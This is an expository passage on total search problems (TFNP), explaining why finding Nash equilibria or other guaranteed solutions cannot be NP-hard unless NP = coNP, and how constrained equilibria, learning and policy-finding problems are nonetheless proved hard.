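# Total search problems: why NP-completeness does not apply when a solution must exist, and how finding safe policies and certificates is proved hard

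## What is a search problem whose solution always exists?

A search problem is a computational problem whose answer is an object, such as a route or a factor of a number, rather than a yes or no. A search problem is total if every valid input has at least one solution. Knowing that a solution exists may not help much in finding it, and the standard example comes from game theory.

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of some players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Players may also randomise, using a mixed strategy that assigns a probability to each action. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Other games have several, and Goldberg (2011),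 in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, gives the stag hunt as an example. Two hunters earn 8 each if both go for the stag, a hunter who goes for a hare earns 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone earns nothing. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. In a third equilibrium, each goes for the stag with probability 1/8, because hunting the stag then earns 1 on average, the same as hunting a hare.

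Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every finite game has an equilibrium. The proof treats a list of mixed strategies, one per player, as a single point in a space. One point counters another if every player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second, so an equilibrium is a point that counters itself. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that such a point exists, but the proof gives no way to find it.

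For two players, the search is a choice among finitely many pairs of action sets. Goldberg notes that once you know which actions each player uses with positive probability, linear programming (a standard and fast technique) yields the probabilities. But a player with 50 actions has about 10<sup>15</sup> possible sets of actions to use, so two such players have about 10<sup>30</sup> pairs of sets. A computer that tests a billion pairs a second would need about forty trillion years to test them all.

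Cleverer methods exist, and for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming solves the whole problem quickly. For games in general, *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) reviewed half a century of algorithms and found that each one either needs exponential time in the worst case or has an unknown running time. Complexity theory studies whether such results reflect a lack of ingenuity or a real obstacle, and it has a well-developed vocabulary for problems with yes-or-no answers.

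### Deciding: P, NP and coNP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. For an input of length n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes n<sup>3</sup> steps needs a billion, which a laptop can do in seconds, while an exponential-time algorithm that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs a 302-digit number of them. P is the class of decision (yes-or-no) problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a system of linear equations has a solution is in P.

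For many other problems a solution is easy to check once somebody supplies it. Take the formula

(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each variable, with or without a "not", is a literal. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula like this one has an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the whole formula true. Here the answer is yes: make a false and b true, and c can be either. Anybody can confirm this by plugging in the values. The assignment is a certificate, a string that lets a fast checker confirm a claim. NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate of this kind.

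In the class coNP, it is instead every "no" that has a short certificate. One example is deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, since a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Certifying a "yes" seems much harder. Adding the clause (a ∨ ¬b) to the formula above makes it unsatisfiable, which one can show by trying all eight assignments of its three variables. But with n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> assignments, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula. If one existed, NP and coNP would be the same class. Goldberg writes that complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

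Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP. Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971. It was still open in late November 2026, when *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described a public attempt on it by a fleet of AI agents. Algorithms for SAT have improved a good deal since 1971. In October 2026 OpenAI published one that handles formulas with n variables and at most k literals per clause, for any fixed k, in time of about 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n), which is still far above any polynomial. This result refuted the long-standing hypothesis that the exponent has to grow in proportion to n, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

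### Reductions and NP-completeness

Nobody has proved that SAT is hard, so theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of problems. A reduction from one problem to another consists of two polynomial-time functions. The function f turns an input of the first problem into an input of the second, and g turns a solution of the second back into a solution of the first. A fast algorithm for the second problem therefore gives a fast algorithm for the first.

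A classic reduction turns SAT into the problem of finding a clique, a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The network has one point for every literal in every clause. Two points are linked if they belong to different clauses and don't contradict each other the way a and ¬a do. A formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when the network has a clique of m points, one from each clause. The formula above gives six points, and b from the first clause, ¬a from the second and ¬a from the third form a clique of three. Making these literals true gives the satisfying assignment, with b true and a false.

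So a fast algorithm for cliques would give a fast algorithm for SAT. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates SAT into the new problem. Translating the new problem into SAT shows only that the new problem is no harder than SAT.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. SAT is NP-complete, and so is the clique problem in its yes-or-no form ("is there a clique of m points?"). An NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP. Researchers have proved thousands of problems NP-complete, and such a proof is the usual reason to stop looking for a fast algorithm that works on every input.

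### From deciding to searching

People usually want the assignment, the clique or the route itself, not just a "yes" that one exists. For SAT the difference hardly matters, because any algorithm that decides whether a formula is satisfiable can also be used to find a satisfying assignment, by fixing one variable at a time and checking that the formula is still satisfiable.

Suppose a program decides satisfiability and outputs "yes" on the formula above. If we set a to true, the formula simplifies to c ∧ ¬c, and the program outputs "no". So a must be false, which leaves only the clause b. We then set b to true, and the program outputs "yes", so we keep that value. Setting c to true also works. With n variables, this method needs at most n + 1 runs of the program, and each run after the first settles one variable.

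Thanks to this trick, complexity theorists could for a long time study search problems through their yes-or-no versions. The search problems also have a class of their own, FNP, which Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument*, defines by means of a relation R between inputs x and possible solutions y. The relation has to meet two conditions:

- a polynomial-time algorithm decides, for any x and y, whether R(x, y) holds;
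- solutions are short, meaning that there is a constant k such that R(x, y) implies |y| ≤ |x|<sup>k</sup>, where |x| is the length of x.

Given x, the search problem is to return some y with R(x, y), or to report that none exists. For SAT, x is a formula and y is a satisfying assignment. A solution is easy to check, but a report that none exists may not be.

### When the answer is always yes

TFNP is the class of search problems that meet both conditions and in which every x has at least one y with R(x, y). The name stands for "total function nondeterministic polynomial time". *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity* (Megiddo and Papadimitriou, 1991) introduced the class.

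Factoring is the example most people know. The input is a whole number x greater than 1, and a solution is any prime number y that divides x. Checking a solution is fast because it takes only one division and a test of whether y is prime, which can be done in polynomial time. The corresponding decision problem is "does x have a prime factor?" The answer is always yes, so a program can solve it by printing "yes" without reading the input. Robere (2026), in *Total Search Problems, Logic, and Proof Complexity*, calls such decision problems boring. Finding a prime factor can take much longer. The length of the input is the number of digits, and for a 600-digit number, the schoolbook method of trying one divisor after another may take around 10<sup>300</sup> divisions. Much faster methods exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer.

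One can still find a prime factor of x by asking yes-or-no questions whose answers aren't known in advance, such as "Does x have a prime factor no larger than k?" Halving the range each time finds the smallest factor after about as many questions as x has binary digits. This approach doesn't carry over so easily to Nash equilibria. The answer to "Does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. The answer may be no if one asks whether there is an equilibrium in which a player uses a particular action, and Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out that this question is NP-complete. Fixing part of the solution, which worked for SAT, here removes the guarantee that a solution exists.

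Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game belongs to TFNP. If the payoffs are fractions, some equilibrium has probabilities that are fractions short enough to write down. We can check it by computing what each action earns on average against the other player's mixed strategy and confirming that each player uses only actions that earn the most. With three or more players, every equilibrium may involve irrational numbers, so the problem has to be to find an approximate one.

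Some problems always have a solution but are not known to be in TFNP, because TFNP also requires that solutions be easy to check. For example, there is always a shortest tour that visits every city on a list, but no one knows a fast way to confirm that a proposed tour is the shortest.

Goldberg uses a maze to show that a solution can obviously exist and still be hard to find. The maze has one entrance, and the task is to find a dead end or a fork. One of these must exist, because a maze without forks is a single corridor, and with no second exit that corridor must reach a dead end. The task is easy when the maze is drawn on paper. Now suppose a small Boolean circuit describes the maze by taking the position of a possible wall on a grid of 2<sup>n</sup> by 2<sup>n</sup> points and outputting whether the wall is there. With n = 100, the grid has about 10<sup>60</sup> points. The circuit is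 still small, and running it a few times is enough to check a proposed dead end, but following the corridor to its end could take longer than the age of the universe.

The total search problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time form the class FP, and nobody knows whether FP is all of TFNP. Papadimitriou asks whether a guarantee that solutions exist always makes them easy to find. If it does, then there is a fast algorithm for factoring, among many other problems. Proving that it doesn't would also prove that P and NP differ, since P = NP would make every problem in TFNP easy. This is one reason why nobody has proved any problem in TFNP hard outright. The usual substitute, a proof of NP-completeness, is almost certainly unavailable as well, so theorists rely on narrower classes such as PPAD, which *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) describes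 as the total search problems reducible to finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Policies and certificates in AI

Several AI tasks have this form or come close to it. Most involve a policy, which is a rule that gives an agent's action, or action probabilities, in each situation. A mixed strategy in rock-paper-scissors is a policy for an agent that faces only one situation. A warehouse robot needs a policy that covers every position it might be in.

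When several agents affect one another over time, a designer may look for equilibrium policies, under which no agent gains by changing only its own policy, sometimes with safety constraints added. If the environment may behave as an adversary, the designer needs a controller, a policy that meets its specification whatever the environment does. If a system is safe, an engineer may want a certificate of safety, such as a set of states that contains the starting state and no dangerous ones, and that the system can never leave. A step-by-step argument from true premises to a false conclusion must contain at least one bad step, so a reviewer who knows that the conclusion is false can search for the bad step knowing that it exists.

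## Why can such a problem not be proved hard by reduction from SAT?

The reduction from SAT to cliques turns a satisfiable formula with m clauses into a network that has a clique of m points, and an unsatisfiable formula into a network that has no such clique. Every input to a total search problem has a solution, so a reduction cannot turn an unsatisfiable formula into an input without one.

That alone doesn't rule out a reduction, because a reduction between search problems could turn every formula into a game and then use an equilibrium of the game to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. In general, a function f turns a formula φ into an instance f(φ) of the total problem, which has a solution y whether or not φ is satisfiable. A second function g then turns y into either a satisfying assignment for φ or the word "unsatisfiable". In the definition used in *How to fit large complexity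 classes into TFNP* (Thapen, 2025), g may read φ as well as y. The function g must be right for every solution y, because an algorithm for the total problem may return any of them.

Megiddo and Papadimitriou proved that such a pair of functions exists only if NP = coNP.

### The proof

Let R be the relation that defines the total problem, so R(f(φ), y) means y is a solution of f(φ). Suppose f and g exist, and take any unsatisfiable formula φ.

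1. Because the problem is total, f(φ) has a solution y.
2. This y is short. For example, if the length of f(φ) is at most the square of the length of φ, and solutions are at most as long as the cube of the instance's length, then y has length at most |φ|<sup>6</sup>.
3. The output of g on φ and y is "unsatisfiable", because g has to be right and φ has no satisfying assignment.

So y can serve as a certificate that φ is unsatisfiable. Given φ and y, anyone can compute f(φ), confirm that R(f(φ), y) holds, run g and read its output, all in polynomial time. Finding y may take much longer, but a certificate only needs to be easy to check.

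A satisfiable formula must also have no such certificate. If φ is satisfiable, g turns every solution of f(φ) into a satisfying assignment, so no string passes both checks. Goldberg (2022), in *Search problems, and total search problems*, observes that g doesn't have to output the word "unsatisfiable". Any output other than a satisfying assignment also proves that φ is unsatisfiable, because g would have output an assignment if φ were satisfiable.

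Every unsatisfiable formula therefore has a short certificate, so the problem of recognising unsatisfiable formulas is in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" in any coNP problem gives an NP problem, which reduces to SAT. The same translation reduces the original problem to recognising unsatisfiable formulas. So all of coNP lies in NP, and swapping "yes" and "no" again shows that all of NP lies in coNP.

Goldberg also proves the converse. If NP = coNP, then unsatisfiable formulas have short certificates, and we can define a search problem in which a solution for a given formula is either a satisfying assignment or a certificate that there is none. This problem is total, its solutions are easy to check, and SAT reduces to it with an f that leaves the formula unchanged. TFNP thus contains an NP-hard problem exactly when NP = coNP. The theorem has to be conditional because an unconditional proof that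 no problem in TFNP is NP-hard would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which nobody has managed.

The argument applies to every problem in TFNP, because it uses nothing specific to games or prime numbers. *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness* (Hubáček, Naor and Yogev, 2016) traces it to the early papers on TFNP and to work on local search from 1988.

### An equilibrium as a refutation

The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) give the proof for two-player games, where the certificate is a Nash equilibrium. Two tiny formulas are enough to see how this would work. The formula x is satisfiable, since we can make x true, and the formula x ∧ ¬x is not. Imagine a reduction in which f turns x into the stag hunt and x ∧ ¬x into rock-paper-scissors. (The pairing is invented, since nobody knows a suitable f.)

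The stag hunt has three equilibria, and an algorithm might return any of them, so g has to output "x is true" for all three. g has to output "unsatisfiable" for the single equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob that x ∧ ¬x is unsatisfiable, and Bob doesn't trust her. She sends him six probabilities, all equal to 1/3. Bob runs f and gets rock-paper-scissors. He works out that, against an opponent who plays each move with probability 1/3, every move wins, draws and loses equally often and so earns 0 on average. Neither player gains by deviating, so Alice's numbers are an equilibrium. He then runs g, which outputs "unsatisfiable". Bob now knows, without having tried any assignments, that none satisfies the formula.

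Alice can't use this method to persuade Bob that x is unsatisfiable. Bob runs f and gets the stag hunt. If Alice sends him one of its three equilibria, g outputs a satisfying assignment. If she sends something else, such as one hunter going for the stag and the other for a hare, Bob notices that the first hunter earns nothing and would earn 1 by switching to a hare.

Trying both values is quicker for a formula with one variable, but f and g would have to work for all formulas. With 1,000 variables, trying every assignment is hopeless, while Alice could still send an equilibrium of polynomial length, since every two-player game has one. The proof works only if Alice has an equilibrium to send, so it doesn't apply when the equilibrium must meet extra requirements, such as a player using a particular action.

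### Reductions that use the solver repeatedly

So far the reduction has used the total problem only once. An oracle reduction is more general. It is a polynomial-time algorithm that may call a solver for the total problem many times and choose each instance based on the earlier solutions. The usual way to find a satisfying assignment with a program that decides satisfiability works the same way, because each formula it tests depends on the previous answers.

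The theorem still holds with this change if the certificate is the whole transcript, meaning the list of solutions the solver returns. Suppose the total problem is factoring, where the solver returns a prime factor of the number it is given. On some unsatisfiable formula, the reduction first calls the solver on 91 and gets 7. It squares 7 and adds 2, then calls the solver on 51 and gets 17. After some more calls, it outputs "unsatisfiable". The transcript for this run begins 7, 17.

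Bob checks the list by rerunning the reduction without a solver. When the reduction calls for a prime factor of 91, he takes the 7 from the list and confirms that it is prime and divides 91. The reduction then computes its next number, 51, and he confirms that 17 is a prime factor of it. If every entry passes and the final output is "unsatisfiable", then the formula is unsatisfiable, because the reduction must give the right answer whichever correct solutions it receives. If the solver had returned 13 instead of 7, the next number would have been 171, but the final output would still have had to be "unsatisfiable". The list is short because the reduction makes only polynomially many calls, each with a short solution.

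The same trick doesn't prove NP = coNP without an assumption, because it needs a solver whose answers Bob can check. A single call to a solver that decides SAT is enough to recognise an unsatisfiable formula, by reversing the output, but the transcript then consists of the word "no", which Bob has no way to check. A correct solver for a total problem always returns a solution, so Bob can check every entry in the transcript.

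The general statement is P<sup>TFNP</sup> ⊆ NP ∩ coNP. In words, if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide a yes-or-no problem using a solver for a problem in TFNP, then both yes and no answers have short certificates. Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*, credit this result to Megiddo and Papadimitriou and also study randomized reductions.

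### Reductions that toss coins

A randomised reduction must be right with overwhelming probability for every formula, but it may err on rare coin tosses. The transcript argument then fails, because if Alice chooses the coin tosses that go into the transcript, she can pick ones for which the reduction errs. Having Bob toss the coins and send them to Alice before she writes the transcript doesn't fix this, because she still chooses the solutions after seeing the coins. An instance may have many solutions, as the stag hunt has three equilibria, so for each sequence of coin tosses she may be able to find solutions that make the reduction err. The reduction is only guaranteed to work with solvers whose answers don't depend on its coins.

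Alice loses this freedom when every instance has exactly one solution. Mahmoody and Xiao prove a more general version of this, for real-valued functions whose values Alice can prove to Bob up to a small error. In their protocol, Bob picks random noise, and both add it to each value and round the result, so Alice can rarely change the outcome by misstating a value slightly. If SAT had a randomised reduction to such a function, Alice could prove to Bob in a short exchange of messages that any unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable, which theorists conjecture is impossible.

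For TFNP as a whole, where solutions need not be unique, Mahmoody and Xiao prove the weaker result that if SAT has a randomised reduction to a problem in TFNP, then SAT is checkable. A checker for SAT, as defined by Blum and Kannan, is a fast randomised algorithm that receives a formula φ and a program P that is supposed to solve SAT, and can run P on any formulas. If P is right on all formulas, the checker gives the right answer for φ. If P gives the wrong answer for φ, the checker either gives the right answer or reports an error. In both cases the checker may fail with small probability.

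An output of "satisfiable" is easy to check, because the checker can use P to build an assignment one variable at a time and then test it. It is difficult to catch a faulty program that outputs "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula.

A randomised reduction from SAT to a total problem would let the checker handle that case. The checker runs the reduction on φ and uses P as the solver, which is possible because every problem in TFNP reduces to SAT. Whenever the reduction needs a solution, the checker uses P to build it bit by bit, then tests it. If the test fails, P must have made a mistake, because a solution exists, and the checker reports an error. If all the tests succeed, the output of the reduction is very probably right. P can't exploit the coin tosses as Alice did, because it is a fixed program that has no access to them. Mahmoody and Xiao derive the result from Beigel's older theorem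 that if two problems reduce to each other, either both are checkable or neither is.

Blum and Kannan asked whether SAT is checkable, and Hubáček and colleagues still described this as a major open question in 2016. Mahmoody and Xiao say that there is no widely held belief either way, so their result suggests that a randomised reduction would be hard to find but gives little reason to think that none exists. Many theorists expect that any yes-or-no problem with a fast randomised algorithm also has a fast deterministic one, but the techniques behind this expectation don't necessarily carry over to algorithms that call a solver, so we can't simply assume that a randomised reduction could be made deterministic. The case against NP-hardness in TFNP is therefore much stronger for deterministic reductions than for randomised ones.

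### Why theorists doubt that NP = coNP

A tautology is a formula that is true under every assignment, such as a ∨ ¬a. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, so if NP = coNP, every tautology has a short proof. Conversely, a proof system can have short proofs for all tautologies only if NP = coNP, as Cook and Reckhow noted in 1979 (cited in Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2018, *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions*).

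Some tautologies have surprisingly short proofs. For example, if 11 pigeons each have one of 10 holes, then at least two pigeons share a hole. Written as a formula, this statement has 110 variables, one for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, and its truth table would have about 10<sup>33</sup> rows. But Cook and Reckhow found polynomial-length proofs of the general version, with n + 1 pigeons and n holes, in a system that lets a proof introduce abbreviations for long formulas. Sam Buss later found polynomial-length proofs without these abbreviations.

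But these proofs rely on a pattern, whereas NP = coNP would require one fixed system with short proofs even for tautologies that have no apparent pattern. There would also be short proofs that a list of cities has no tour under 1,000 kilometres, or that no input in a given range makes a given neural network misbehave, whenever those claims are true.

Another reason for doubt comes from the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with NP and coNP. An NP problem is to decide whether some short string passes a fast test, and a coNP problem is to decide whether all short strings pass one. Problems on the next level combine the two, such as deciding whether some formula shorter than φ agrees with φ on every assignment. Knowing the shorter formula doesn't obviously help much, because one still has to confirm that it agrees with φ on all 2<sup>n</sup> assignments. Each further level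 adds another alternation between "some" and "all", and theorists generally believe that each level contains harder problems than the one before.

If NP = coNP, all of these levels collapse into NP. Checking that two formulas agree on every assignment is in coNP, so their agreement would have a short certificate. Alice could then send Bob the shorter formula with this certificate, which would put the problem in NP. Repeating this step removes each further alternation. According to Mahmoody and Xiao, even the weaker assumption that unsatisfiable formulas have short interactive proofs of the kind described above would collapse the hierarchy to its second level.

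None of this proves that NP and coNP differ. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP then both classes equal P. The new algorithm of October 2026 showed that beliefs about SAT can be wrong, but it doesn't supply short proofs of unsatisfiability. In November 2026 Fleming and colleagues still gave Megiddo and Papadimitriou's theorem as the reason NP-hardness alone is unlikely to show that problems in TFNP are hard.

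### Hard without being NP-hard

The theorem leaves open whether problems in TFNP are hard, because a problem can be hard without being NP-hard. Ladner proved that if P ≠ NP, then NP contains problems that are neither in P nor NP-complete. His examples are artificial. Factoring is a natural candidate for such a problem, but Goldberg points out that P ≠ NP is not enough to show that it is one. That requires assuming both that factoring has no polynomial-time algorithm and that NP ≠ coNP.

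Buss (2012), in *Total NP Functions I*, gives a short proof that if all problems in TFNP were easy, every problem in NP ∩ coNP would be in P. Each input to a problem in NP ∩ coNP has a certificate for either "yes" or "no", so finding a certificate is a total search problem, and solving it decides the original question. For example, the full list of prime factors of x certifies the answer, yes or no, to whether x has a prime factor no larger than k.

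The theorem also gives no reason to think that TFNP is hard, since it would hold even if P = NP, which would make all of these problems easy. Even assuming that the polynomial hierarchy has infinitely many levels, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, may not help. Hubáček and colleagues cite a result of Buhrman and others about an oracle, an imaginary device that all algorithms may consult. With this oracle, every problem in TFNP is easy but the hierarchy is still infinite. Many of the standard arguments in complexity theory, including the transcript argument, work equally well with any oracle, so no argument of that sort can derive the hardness of TFNP from an infinite hierarchy.

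These obstacles all concern worst-case hardness, where a reduction has to handle every formula. Hubáček and colleagues avoid them by starting from the stronger assumption that some problem in NP is hard on randomly drawn inputs. They prove that some problem in TFNP is then also hard on randomly drawn inputs, provided that one either makes a further technical assumption or allows algorithms a little extra information for each input length.

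## Which guarantees of existence rule out NP-hardness, and which do not?

Megiddo and Papadimitriou's theorem applies to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game because every such game has one. A search problem can still be NP-hard if someone promises a solution only for the inputs that will come up in practice, or if a theorem guarantees a solution but not one that meets all of the user's requirements.

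### When somebody only promises a solution

Suppose a program for finding satisfying assignments is intended only for satisfiable formulas. On a satisfiable formula of length n, it outputs a satisfying assignment within n<sup>3</sup> steps. On other formulas it may do anything, including run forever.

Suppose a program finds a satisfying assignment within n<sup>3</sup> steps for every satisfiable formula of length n. We can use it to decide whether any formula is satisfiable by running it for n<sup>3</sup> steps and checking whether its output satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, or if there is no output, the formula is unsatisfiable, because otherwise the program would have found an assignment in time. So the program can exist only if P = NP, and finding an assignment is NP-hard even when we are promised that one exists. We can call this the clock argument.

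The clock argument fails for Nash equilibria because a correct program finds one in every game, so finding one doesn't show whether a formula is satisfiable. The argument also doesn't show that NP = coNP, because the program's output on an unsatisfiable formula gives Bob nothing he can check.

This difficulty comes from promises that nobody knows how to check quickly, such as the promise that a formula is satisfiable. Promises that are easy to check don't cause it. For example, if somebody promises that a game is zero-sum, we can add up the payoffs and reject the input if the promise is false.

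### When the solution must meet extra requirements

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, but not one that meets further conditions. Gilboa and Zemel (1989) proved in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which each player earns at least a given amount. It is also NP-complete to decide whether there is an equilibrium that avoids certain actions, or one that uses every action on a given list.

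Conitzer and Sandholm (2008), in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, derived most of these results from a single reduction from SAT. It turns a formula into a game in which each player names a literal, a variable or a clause, or else plays a special action f. Take the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c), which has three variables. Each player then has 13 actions, with these payoffs:

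- If both players name literals, each earns 2, unless the literals contradict each other, in which case each earns −1.
- A player who names a variable earns 0 if the opponent names a literal of that variable, and 3 if the opponent names any other literal.
- A player who names a clause earns 0 if the opponent names a literal in that clause, and 3 if the opponent names any other literal.
- Against an opponent who names a variable or a clause, every action except f earns −1.
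- Playing f earns 2 against anything except f. If both play f, each earns a tiny amount, say 0.001, and any other action earns 0 against f.

Both players playing f is an equilibrium, since a player who switches earns 0 instead of 0.001. Now suppose each player instead chooses ¬a, b or c with probability 1/3 each. These literals form a satisfying assignment, and each player earns 2. Switching to a variable earns 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 2. Switching to a clause earns at most 2, because every clause contains at least one of the three literals. No other action earns more than 2, so this is also an equilibrium.

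Adding the clause (a ∨ ¬b) makes the formula unsatisfiable. The new clause contains none of ¬a, b and c, so a player who names it earns 3 every time, and the players' strategies are no longer an equilibrium. Every other assignment also leaves some clause unsatisfied, and Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the only equilibrium left is for both players to play f.

So an algorithm that decides whether both players can get at least 2 in equilibrium also decides whether the formula is satisfiable. The same is true of an algorithm that decides whether the first player can avoid f in equilibrium. An algorithm that finds an arbitrary equilibrium doesn't help, because it may return the one where both players play f, which exists for every formula. A promise that some equilibrium gives both players at least 2 doesn't make it easy to find one. If an algorithm could do so quickly given that promise, we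 could decide whether any formula is satisfiable by running the algorithm on the formula's game, stopping it at its time limit, and checking whether it had output such an equilibrium.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an equilibrium with even a thousandth of the highest total equilibrium payoff, because the payoff when both players play f can be as small as we like. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this using formulas with at least four variables, which give games without negative payoffs. Gilboa and Zemel's reduction doesn't show this, because once we add a constant to make its payoffs nonnegative, the good equilibrium pays only slightly more than the one that always exists.

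A user may also want an equilibrium without randomisation. Rock-paper-scissors has none, so Nash's theorem can't guarantee one. If the input lists the payoff for every combination of actions, we can test every combination. The question is much harder for Markov games, in which the players' actions move the game from one state to another. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether a Markov game has an equilibrium without randomisation is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes every problem in NP. The result holds even for two players who learn nothing about what happened earlier in the game.

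But extra requirements don't always make a problem hard. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. Gilboa and Zemel point out that the conditions for such an equilibrium are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the combinations. A minimum payoff for each player is also a linear inequality, so linear programming still solves the problem in polynomial time. A limit on the number of actions each player uses is not a linear condition, and they prove that the problem with this limit is NP-hard even for correlated equilibria.

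### Learning when a good rule exists

A learner sees examples labeled positive or negative, and learning theory often assumes that some rule of a particular form gives every example its correct label. This promise is called realizability. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) studies when a polynomial-time algorithm can then find a good rule of the same form. For any error rate ε and any distribution of examples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − ε, find a rule that mislabels at most a fraction ε of the positive examples and at most a fraction ε of the negative ones.

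One such form is 3-term DNF, an "or" of three terms that are each an "and" of literals, such as (a ∧ b) ∨ (¬c ∧ d) ∨ e. Pitt and Valiant prove that no algorithm can learn rules of this form, in the sense just described, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

The proof for three terms can start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. Each point i gets a true-or-false feature x<sub>i</sub>. Each point also gets one positive example, in which only that point's feature is false. Each link gets one negative example, in which only the features of its two points are false.

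A valid colouring gives a rule that fits these examples. For each colour, we take the features of all points that do not have that colour and join them with "and". A triangle needs a different colour for each point, so its rule is (x<sub>2</sub> ∧ x<sub>3</sub>) ∨ (x<sub>1</sub> ∧ x<sub>3</sub>) ∨ (x<sub>1</sub> ∧ x<sub>2</sub>). This rule requires at least two features to be true, which holds for the three positive examples but not for the three negative ones. Pitt and Valiant also show how to turn any three-term rule that fits back into a colouring. Four points all linked to one another have no valid colouring, so no three-term rule fits their four positive and six negative examples.

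We can therefore use a learner to decide whether a network has a valid colouring. We draw the examples uniformly from the two lists and set ε below the error that a single mislabelled example would cause. If a colouring exists, the learner very probably finds a rule that makes no mistakes. If none exists, the promise is false, and the learner either runs out of time or outputs a rule that makes a mistake. As in the clock argument, we can tell the two cases apart by testing any rule it outputs on every example.

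The hardness result depends on the form of the output. Pitt and Valiant show that learning becomes possible if the algorithm may answer with an "and" of clauses that have up to three literals each. With 100 features there are only about 1.3 million such clauses, and the algorithm can keep those that no positive example violates. The hardness proof no longer works because a rule of this form fits the examples for any network, with one clause, x<sub>i</sub> ∨ x<sub>j</sub>, for each link between points i and j. Finding a rule that fits therefore gives no information about colourings.

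*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) contrasts results of this kind with proofs that some functions are hard to predict whatever form the prediction rule takes. Those proofs need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, usually cryptographic ones.

### Learning a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each, and collects rewards. For a policy π, let q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) be the agent's expected total reward if it takes action a in state s and then follows π. There may be exponentially many states, so theorists usually assume that these values have some simple structure.

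Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q<sup>π</sup>-Realizability*, assume that for every policy π in a given set, q<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is a weighted sum of d known features of s and a. The weights are unknown and may differ across policies and time steps. In their main theorem, the set consists of greedy policies, each of which scores the available actions by a weighted sum of a second list of features and takes the highest-scoring one. The learner may query a simulator about any state and action, and must find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in the set.

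Karimi and Tan prove that this is NP-hard for ε ≤ 0.05. Their reduction starts from a formula with three literals per clause. The agent sets one variable at each step, and its reward at the end is the fraction of clauses satisfied. For (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), the reward is 1 for six of the eight assignments and 1/2 for the other two. If a formula is satisfiable, the best policy has reward 1, so a policy within 0.05 of it satisfies at least 95% of the clauses. Håstad had already proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together.

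Karimi and Tan construct features for which the realizability assumption holds exactly, so every input keeps the promise, unlike in the colouring proof. A near-optimal policy also always exists, since some policy in the set is the best. The problem can still be NP-hard because a near-optimal policy is not easy to recognise. Checking that a policy is within 0.05 of the best requires knowing roughly how good the best one is. Finding the shortest tour falls outside TFNP for the same reason.

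A stronger promise can make the problem easy. If the features represent q<sup>π</sup> for all policies, not only those in the set, there are efficient algorithms that use the simulator. Karimi and Tan leave open whether their problem stays hard when the same features describe both the rewards and the policies. They proved an exponential lower bound for policies that randomise, but the proof assumed a hypothesis about SAT that the October 2026 algorithm refuted.

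### Making a promise problem total

For some promises, we can get a total problem by accepting a second kind of answer. *Unique End of Potential Line* (Fearnley, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) explains this with contractions. A function f is a contraction if there is a constant c < 1 such that the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most c times the distance between x and y, for all points x and y. Banach proved that every contraction has exactly one fixed point, a point x with f(x) = x. But if we are promised that a function is a contraction, we cannot in general check this in advance.

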